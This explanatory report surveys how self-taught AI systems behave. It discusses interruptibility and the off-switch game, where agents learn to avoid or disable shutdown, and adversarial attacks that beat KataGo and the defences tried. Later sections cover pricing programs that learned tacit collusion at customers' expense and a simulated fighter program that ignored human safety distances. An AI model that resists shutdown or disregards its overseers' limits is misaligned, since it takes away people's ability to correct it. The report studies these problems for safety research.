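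AlphaGo Zero cannot choose whether to resist being switched off, because no Go move affects the computer it runs on. It also cannot learn that stopping is bad, because a halted game has no result to learn from. To have that choice, an agent would need at least three things: an action that affects the switch or the person holding it, a reward that it loses by stopping, and a way to connect the two, either from past interruptions or from a model of the world good enough to predict them.

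Agents faced a similar situation with their opponents in one of OpenAI's variants of hide-and-seek, where the seekers earned points by eating food and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but while the seekers still couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and boxed them in. The hiders had learned to disable in advance the agents that would reduce their reward, though these agents were opponents rather than supervisors with an off switch.

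### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns by trial and error might come to avoid interruptions just because they lower its reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, defined what it would take to prevent this and showed that some common methods already do. The difference between two of those methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, makes the idea clear. Each keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow action $a$ in situation $s$. After the agent receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new situation $s'$, the methods move the old estimate toward different targets:

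$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, and $\gamma$ is the discount for delay. Q-learning updates as if the agent will take the best next action, whether or not it does.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past an operator, worth 1, or a long route, worth 0.8. On half of its trips by the short route, the operator makes it turn back, which is worth 0. Sarsa includes the forced turns in its average, so its estimate for the short route falls to about 0.5 and the robot learns to go the long way, where the operator can't reach it. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action even when the operator forces a turn, so its estimate stays at 1 and the robot keeps passing the operator.

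Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible too. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an ideal learner that no real computer could run can have this property, at least in deterministic worlds that a computer could simulate. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the approach roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

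The result depends on treating the interruption as a change in the robot's action. If the training data instead recorded each interruption as a job that ended with a reward of 0, Q-learning would also learn a value of 0.5, and the robot would take the long way round. Even when the method works, it only keeps interruptions from teaching the agent to avoid them. The operator still has to notice the problem in time to press the button.

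### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, $U$, it doesn't know for sure. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth

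$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

so it is never worse than the other choices.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm. Even if the person makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 3.5. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting for the same person is worth only 7.5, so the robot does better by ignoring the person.

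The incentive therefore depends on the robot being unsure what the person wants and the person deciding reasonably well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and requires that an agent neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and that it do its job well the rest of the time. The paper treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

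The agent that expected 0.9 from disabling its switch had no uncertainty about its goal, so the person's decision to stop it gave it no information about that goal. Agents trained on a fixed reward normally have no such uncertainty, whether or not they have seen human examples. To make one defer as the robot does, designers would have to give it uncertainty about its goal and some knowledge of how people choose, both of which a system that has learned entirely without people initially lacks.

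## How self-taught systems handle unfamiliar opponents and human partners

A program trained by self-play has played only with copies of itself, which share its habits and mistakes. In use, it may face an opponent who plays differently from any of those copies, or have to work with people whose habits are unfamiliar to it. Researchers have tested both situations. Some of their experiments also compare versions of nearly the same system with and without human data, which the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master could not do.

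### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it. It learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, although Wu also gave it a few hand-made inputs, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to exploit one particular system's errors, against KataGo.

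The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage came from training before the match, because the researchers had a copy of KataGo. They couldn't see its network's parameters, but they could get its move probabilities and value estimate for any position. The attacker started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It played early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

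The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo's search was switched off. It secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, apparently because its evaluation put it far ahead. The attacker also passed, which ended the game. Under the rules used for computer Go, the scattered stones kept that territory from counting toward KataGo's score. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

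Because a Go player might dismiss that as a quirk of the scoring rules, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost every game. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

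KataGo also lost most games when it used search. When it ran 4,096 simulations before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 973 of 1,000 games. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. This attacker took more computation to train, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues also describe separate work in which Timbers and others used a similar method to win 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations a move.

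### A strategy that a person can copy

The attacker is a bad Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat the attacker by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's page *Human games*.

Another member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without computer help. Pelrine beat KataGo and another self-taught program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations a move. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. In the game Pelrine lost, the trick worked, but the program was far enough ahead elsewhere on the board to win anyway. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose. Wang and colleagues call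 Pelrine a Go expert, while the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur.

The attacker did less well against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against a third self-taught program, ELF OpenGo. Those figures are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to novices and was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. People have since used the ring strategy by hand against ELF OpenGo and two more programs, FineArt and Sai, so a whole family of programs shares the weakness. Keeping a system secret is therefore an unreliable safeguard, because a person can learn an attack from a public program and use it on a private one.

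Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily, and with good results, for about three years by then. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses, even though a person could learn how from some game records.

### Why self-play left the flaw in place

If neither copy in a self-play game has learned how to attack a ring, rings survive in training, and the results reinforce the system's rating of them as safe. An opponent that tried the attack even occasionally would supply evidence that rings are vulnerable, but a copy that also rates them as safe has no reason to try it.

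Wu has suggested how the belief might arise. KataGo's network has convolutional layers, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with nearby points. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, such a network could pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the total can travel round and the network can count the same liberties again, so a group with 8 liberties might look as if it had 16. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

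Wang and colleagues found some support for the idea that the ring itself causes the mistake. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, leaving the score, the liberties and the best moves almost the same. Many versions of KataGo gave the original and altered positions completely different evaluations. A few groups of activations in the 26th layer also changed sharply when the ring was broken, but the researchers looked there only because earlier attacks had revealed what to look for.

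### Three defenses and what beat them

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours picking positions with rings, and about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 400 games against the new version with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations a move, still by capturing rings.

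In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense after much more training, as well as two other defenses. They found a ring attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move. They also found an attack that used no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group that seemed dead survives. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, though it did worse against deeper search. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used larger, longer rings and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at 65,536 simulations.

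In the second defense, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the current attacker. But the last attacker still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 simulations, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defender. To people, the attacks looked much alike from round to round and each was about as easy to stop as the last, but KataGo had to learn to stop them almost one at a time.

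The researchers also trained a fresh attacker that had seen none of the intermediate rounds. Using less than 5% of the defender's computation, it won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had improved rapidly against stronger search once it learned its winning strategy, so the arms race did make a low-compute attack much less effective against a defender that searched more.

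The third defense tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which lets every point on the board exchange information directly with every other. They trained it by self-play until, by their estimate, it matched the best human players when given enough search. A specially trained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations, again with rings. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations. So passing totals from stone to stone can't be the whole cause, although it may make the problem worse.

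Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Finding attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defense in the arms race. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover every possible attack. That seems possible in Go, where an attacker can only choose among legal moves. But whoever releases a program has to find all its flaws before an opponent finds one.

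### Programs trained on human games

Convolutional networks had been ruled out as the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues named self-play as another likely one. A program that faces only one opponent, which matches its strength and reasons the same way, may get stuck with a method of judging groups that works on everything except rings. If so, a network that learned from people should do better.

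In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a study of network design, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games by strong human players on a Go server, with no self-play. One network was convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each network then played the original ring attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already had a ring on the board. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

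Networks trained only on human games share the flaw because large rings are rare in those games too. The players could presumably have handled a ring if they had met one, but their games contain few examples of how to do it. Human data may not show what people would have done in a situation that never came up.

We can't tell from the experiment whether human games make the flaw less common. No self-taught network was tested in the same way, and starting with the ring in place removes the attacker's hardest task, luring its opponent into building one. Ju and colleagues expect that self-play would make their mixed network more resistant, contrary to the suspicion about self-play. Neither guess has been tested directly. The network's design made a large difference even with the same training data, whereas Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer remained vulnerable after self-play.

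A hand-written program could count liberties exactly with a short routine, so it would not make this mistake, though the hand-written Go programs before neural networks lost to people in many other ways. The ring failure therefore seems to come from a network learning from games with few rings. It doesn't depend on whether people or copies of the program played those games.

### Why self-play can be enough against an opponent

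In some games, a player needs to know nothing about an opponent to be safe. Suppose two players have exactly opposed interests, so whatever one wins the other loses. Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the first player's average result when that player follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\sigma$. An equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ guarantees

$$u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \ge\ v\quad\text{for every }\sigma,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game, the result when both sides play perfectly. If the game treats the players alike, $v$ is 0, and the equilibrium player never loses on average.

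In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to choose each option a third of the time. This policy wins, draws and loses equally often against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. A program that found it through self-play would need no human examples to avoid losing to people in the long run, but it wouldn't take full advantage of the player who always chooses rock.

The guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. A learner that always adapts to its own latest version may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without reaching one. Wang and colleagues point out that some idealized forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, for instance by responding to the average of all past play. The 97% loss rate shows that KataGo had not reached one, because an equilibrium player who takes Black and White equally often can't lose more than half of its games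 to any opponent.

This also means that bad play against unfamiliar opponents might be fixed without human data. Wang and colleagues list several possible fixes that don't require human games, including training against a varied population of opponents and methods that track how much better each alternative choice would have done. Programs using the latter have beaten professional poker players. Some of these fixes need far more computation than ordinary self-play.

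### Why self-play is not enough with a partner

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep right or both keep left, each gets +1. If they choose different sides, they crash and each gets −1. There are two equilibria, and each is perfect if everyone follows it. A self-taught driver that settles on the left earns +1 in every training run, but −1 every time it meets people who keep right.

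Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. If such a game has several equilibria, a player can use a policy from any of them and still be sure of the value $v$, whichever equilibrium the opponent's policy comes from. But partners need policies that match. The reward during training doesn't show a mismatch, because the driver that learned to keep left and the one that learned to keep right both have perfect scores.

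Conventions can be much harder to spot than a choice of lane. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players share a single score and see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other only a limited number of hints about a card's color or number. Two copies of a program could come to use the hint "red" to mean "play your oldest card". That convention would work well between the copies but ruin the game for a person who took the hint literally.

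Diplomacy adds rivalry, with seven players competing for control of a map of Europe. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer from each other's moves who is cooperating with whom. Following an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a player a good result, because the other six may be following a different equilibrium. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cite both games as cases where self-taught agents developed conventions that suited each other but transferred poorly to human partners. They attribute this to an incomplete reward. If several ways of playing earn the same score, the program can't learn from the score which one people use.

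### A penalty for departing from human habits

Researchers working on Diplomacy dealt with this by training a model to predict what people do and penalizing the agent for departing from it. The agents cooperated better with people as a result, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. In its simplest form, the method looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)]-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau),\qquad D(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

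Here $Q(a)$ is how well action $a$ is expected to turn out, and $\tau$ is the human policy, the probability that a person would choose each action. The divergence $D$ is 0 if the agent behaves exactly as people do, and increases as its behavior departs from theirs. $\lambda$ sets how much weight $D$ gets. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

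Suppose an agent is driving toward a narrow gap in traffic. Going through at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth 0.9 because it takes longer. People wait 90% of the time. With no penalty, the agent always goes. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, always going incurs a penalty of $0.1\times\log(1/0.1)\approx 0.23$ and scores 0.77, while always waiting scores about 0.89. The best policy waits about 77% of the time and scores 0.92.

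If going would cause a crash worth −1, the same formula makes the agent wait almost every time, even though it still assumes that people go 10% of the time. The agent therefore follows human habits when actions are about equally good, but follows the reward when one action is much worse. This is roughly what a designer wants for conventions. But if $\lambda$ is too small, the habits stop mattering. At 0.01, the agent would go through the gap more than 99.9% of the time in the earlier case, where going causes no crash.

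### Half an hour of human driving

Driving combines the two problems. Each driver wants to get somewhere, and all rely on unwritten rules about following distance, merging and whose turn it is. Cornelisse and colleagues observe that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road.

One solution is to write the missing rules into the reward. GIGAFLOW, a large self-play driving project from 2025, produced cautious, natural-looking driving without human driving records. To do so, its designers used nine separately tuned reward terms and randomly varied the simulated world. They still put in a good deal of human knowledge about driving, as Sony AI did with its collision penalties in Gran Turismo.

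To find out what human data would add, Cornelisse and colleagues limited the reward to +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The agents trained by self-play on 20 billion steps of simulated driving, equal to about 63 years. For the version with human data, the researchers first trained a small network to copy recorded human drivers, froze it, and penalized the self-taught agent for diverging from it. They reversed the direction of the divergence in the formula above, so the penalty falls mainly on an agent that almost never does something people often do.

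Each agent then controlled one car in each of 10,000 recorded traffic scenes that it had not trained on, while everyone else repeated their recorded movements.

| Human driving data | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Arrived without either kind of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
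| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The last column also counts collisions that were not the agent's fault. With half an hour of human data, the agent caused a third as many collisions. This is the report's clearest example of a failure that becomes less common when designers add human data and change nothing else.

But the agent also left the road more than twice as often, and its overall success rate hardly changed. Human data affected the kind of accident much more than the number of failed trips. With ten minutes of human data, the agent did worse overall than with none, perhaps because a network trained on so little driving guided it poorly.

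The severity of an agent's collisions can matter more than their number, and human data also reduced severity. Among the collisions that the purely self-taught agent caused, 23% involved a change of speed above 15 miles an hour, where the risk of serious injury rises steeply, compared with 2% for the agent with human data. Much of the difference came from pace. The purely self-taught agent finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, while the other agent took 6.4, because a reward that loses value with delay favors arriving as soon as possible. People want to arrive on time but seldom rush to save a fraction of a second. The agent with human data also kept a greater distance from the car in front and gave way at intersections.

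Copying people without self-play worked far less well at this scale. An imitation model trained on half an hour of data caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. With 52 days of data, the rate fell to 1.6%, still more than twice that of the self-taught agent with 30 minutes of human data. Yet the imitation model trained on 52 days of data scored higher on a standard measure of how closely simulated driving resembles human driving, at 0.755 compared with 0.725 for the combined method and 0.680 for pure self-play. The combined method was thus slightly less humanlike than imitation alone but much better at avoiding collisions.

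A similar earlier study, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), guided self-play with a model trained on much more human driving, the full set of recordings from which Cornelisse and colleagues took their half hour. It added a reward for actions to which the model assigned a high probability and a penalty for diverging from the model. Realism rose from 0.710 to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the best imitation model, and the average distance between the agent's path and the recorded one fell from about 12.7 meters to 4.1. During training, however, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements, even in the version without the human model. Cornelisse and colleagues, whose own agents controlled everyone on the road in training, point out that these replayed movements make it hard to tell what the guiding model contributed.

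Even the purely self-taught agent used some human data. Its training scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from recordings of real driving, so it practiced in situations that human drivers had created. It had no record of what those drivers did next.

The tests also don't show that the agents can drive with people. When an agent does something odd, a recorded driver doesn't brake and may hit it from behind, whereas a real driver might slow down, sound the horn, or try to guess what the agent will do. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the agents trained with human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results would carry over to real roads.

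Agents trained directly against recorded traffic caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, fewer than the self-taught agents that also used human data. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they shared the road with copies of themselves, because they had learned to deal only with drivers who never react. Training only with human partners can make a program too dependent on them, much as self-play makes it too dependent on itself.

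### Which failures human data reduces

Human data reduced failures to follow conventions because people follow many conventions in their ordinary behavior. Almost any half hour of driving shows people giving way, keeping their distance and slowing down near others. The data helps only with the conventions it contains, so an agent trained on recordings from American roads would keep right in London, where traffic keeps left.

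Training on human games doesn't reliably help with situations that people rarely meet. A network trained on a million human Go games was still vulnerable to the ring attack. A different kind of human contribution did help KataGo. Wu picked out positions it was getting wrong, though even this mainly protected it against known attacks. Penalizing an agent for departing from human habits doesn't fix a wrong goal either. If the reward strongly favors a harmful action, a weak penalty won't prevent it, and a strong one will also stop the agent from finding better ways to do its job.

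Poor cooperation with people is therefore more plausibly a distinctive problem of learning without human data than bad play against unfamiliar opponents is. This is a matter of degree, because a more detailed reward produced considerate driving in GIGAFLOW. A system needs some source of information about human habits, and recorded examples are an easy way to supply it.

The two problems also call for different kinds of testing. Developers can test whether a program cooperates with people by letting it work with a sample of the people it will meet, somewhere its mistakes do no harm, and counting what goes wrong. KataGo's developers would have learned very little from testing it against a sample of ordinary opponents. They needed people to try to make it fail, and to try again after each repair.

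## What happened when learned strategies were put to use

Outside games, programs have used learned strategies to set prices, run cooling equipment and fly fighter jets. Some of the evidence comes from simulations, which researchers can inspect fully, and some from real systems whose owners disclose little. In each case, human control depended on who could see what the system was doing, who could stop it and who could change it.

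### Two programs that learned not to compete

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which learning programs set the prices of two firms. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, based only on what the two firms had charged in the period before. The programs had no records of human pricing, no information about customers, no way to send each other messages, and no instructions to cooperate. Each program's only objective was to increase its own firm's long-run profit.

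The programs used Q-learning, the method that kept the delivery robot on the short route past its operator. Each had a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ when the firms' last pair of prices was $s$. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, the table had 3,375 entries. After earning a profit $\pi$ and reaching a new pair of prices $s'$, a program moved one of them part of the way toward the Q-learning target, with profit as the reward:

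$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_b Q(s',b)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and $\delta$ is the discount for delay. In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.15 and $\delta$ was 0.95. Suppose an entry is 6, the firm earns 0.32, and the best entry for the new pair of prices is 6.2. The term in brackets is $0.32+0.95\times6.2=6.21$, so the entry rises to $0.85\times6+0.15\times6.21\approx6.03$.

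At first the programs chose prices at random. The chance of a random choice fell to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. The rest of the time, each program charged the price with the highest entry.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compared the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ after learning with the profit $\pi^N$ they would earn by competing and the profit $\pi^M$ they would earn by pricing like a monopoly:

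$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

The average $\Delta$ in the main experiment was 0.85, equivalent to a firm earning 18.5 when competition would earn it 10 and monopoly pricing 20. The average stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, and fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

The programs might have kept prices high only because they had failed to learn that undercutting a rival was profitable. To test for collusion, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. This price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers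 removed the programs' memory, which left the programs unable to respond to a rival's cut, prices were close to competitive.

The researchers could see everything the programs did and what they would do in any situation, and could stop or change them at will. But they found the strategies hard to describe, because each set a price for each of 225 situations and the details varied from one run to the next. The programs earned each firm the higher profit it wanted, at its customers' expense, so they weren't gaming their reward.

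### Whether real programs could learn this

With mid-range settings, the pricing programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 97 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) raises this slow learning as an objection, using the example of German gas stations, where prices change about once an hour.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. But a program learns to coordinate with the particular rival it trains against. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. The measure then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Self-taught drivers have the same problem with human conventions, though poor coordination between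 firms' programs benefits the public.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) also describes learning in a live market as likely infeasible. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which collusion broke down when programs moved from training to the market, and states that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning in real pricing software.

Another objection concerns exploration. A rival that picks prices at random can't punish a price cut, so a program facing it has no reason to keep its own price high. Q-learning programs that explore enough don't collude, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices can lock in once experimentation ends. It also cites Abada and Lambin's view that apparent collusion comes from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated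 programs.

The best reply is that the trained programs made almost no mistakes. In about half of the runs in the main experiment, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their possible profit. Limited exploration may explain how the programs reached high prices, and the threat of a price war explains why they kept prices high. The simulation is therefore good evidence that collusion is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens.

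### German gas stations

Gas stations in Germany have had to report price changes to a public authority since 2013. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. They observed a real market and couldn't see which stations used the software.

The researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four signs in a summary with the same title: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, they found the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within a four-week window, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and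 most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would, reasoning that headquarters helped with the cost. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. The effect was much weaker for stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software reduced competition and didn't just predict demand better.

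In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. When both stations in a two-station market used it, each became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Both findings are consistent with the programs having learned to punish price cuts.

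However, the data cover only prices, so they aren't enough to determine whether two stations used the same product, or whether either product learned by trial and error. A hand-written rule that matched every price cut would produce similar responses, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. The year-long delay is better evidence of learning, though station managers could have spent that year adjusting the software. Developers say their products first train on past prices and sales, so this isn't a case of learning without human data.

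Anyone could see the prices, but only the owners and their suppliers could inspect, change or switch off the software. The developers said most of their customers let it run without human intervention. Owners whose margins were rising had little reason to interfere, and the costs fell on people who could not stop the software.

### The law on learned prices

Competition law in most places forbids firms to agree on prices, including when they use software to carry out the agreement. But Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if this leads to collusion without communication.

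Legal developments since then have mostly concerned pricing software that competitors share. In August 2025 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software, because the licenses themselves did not restrain trade. A California law that took effect in January 2026 restricts pricing software that several businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It applies when businesses use the software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when one business coerces another into adopting the software's recommended prices. The law probably would not cover two firms whose separate programs learned to avoid price wars.

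Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues make a similar proposal and point out that nobody can test a human manager this way. Such tests would help, but the drop to 20% with new partners shows that a program might compete with the regulator's simulated rival and still collude with the real rival whose behavior it has learned.

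### Cooling Google's data centers

In 2016 Google began using software to recommend settings for the fans, pumps and other equipment that cool its data centers. Operators decided whether to follow the recommendations. The system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could do it. Whittlestone and colleagues predicted that economic pressure would reduce human oversight, but in this case the operators asked for the change themselves.

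*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic version, which was already running in several data centers. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the actions that should use the least energy within its safety limits, without anyone approving them individually.

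The system discards actions whose outcomes it predicts with low confidence and checks the rest against limits that operators have written. A separate controller in the building then checks the remaining actions again. If the system breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time and return to the older hand-written rules.

Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The engineers had restricted what the system could do, accepting smaller savings for more safety. The figures come from the system's developers. The 30% and the earlier 40% may use different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the restrictions reduced savings.

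The system also surprised its operators, for instance by using winter weather to cool the water more than normal. They could accept this without a full explanation because they could measure the temperature and the energy use. People have no similarly reliable way to check a move in the middle of a Go game.

This case is weaker evidence about learning without human data. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* called the method reinforcement learning, but Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict the effects of actions from operating data. They describe nothing that resembles self-play.

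### Head-on attacks in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. The winner, Falco, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger in all five fights. Its developer, the small company Heron Systems, had trained Falco by reinforcement learning on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 other programs, Aviation Week reported in *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential for Teaming with Humans*.

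Falco flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Air Force training rules forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking such head-on shots. The rules prevent accidents, and the distance also protects pilots from flying into the wreckage of a plane they have just hit.

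The simulator did not enforce these rules, so nothing in its training led Falco to follow them. A program trained on records of human pilots would probably have learned some of their caution, as the driving agents did from half an hour of human data. But it's not clear that Falco's attack was a mistake. Banger said the training rules had made him reluctant to fly that way, and that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the shot.

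The simulation also favored Falco, which always had the exact position and motion of both aircraft. Hard turns put no physical force on either side. But the programs couldn't learn during the event, while Banger could change tactics between fights.

Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each command. Heron's engineers could still change its behavior between rounds. Earlier versions had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations, and the engineers focused on fixing this before the final. When Banger took the last fight down to low altitude, Falco stayed above the minimum.

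### Learned pilots in a real aircraft

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to test flights of a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can carry AI pilots. The first flights with AI in control, in December 2022, showed some differences from the simulations, according to GPS Daily's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots aboard could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software.

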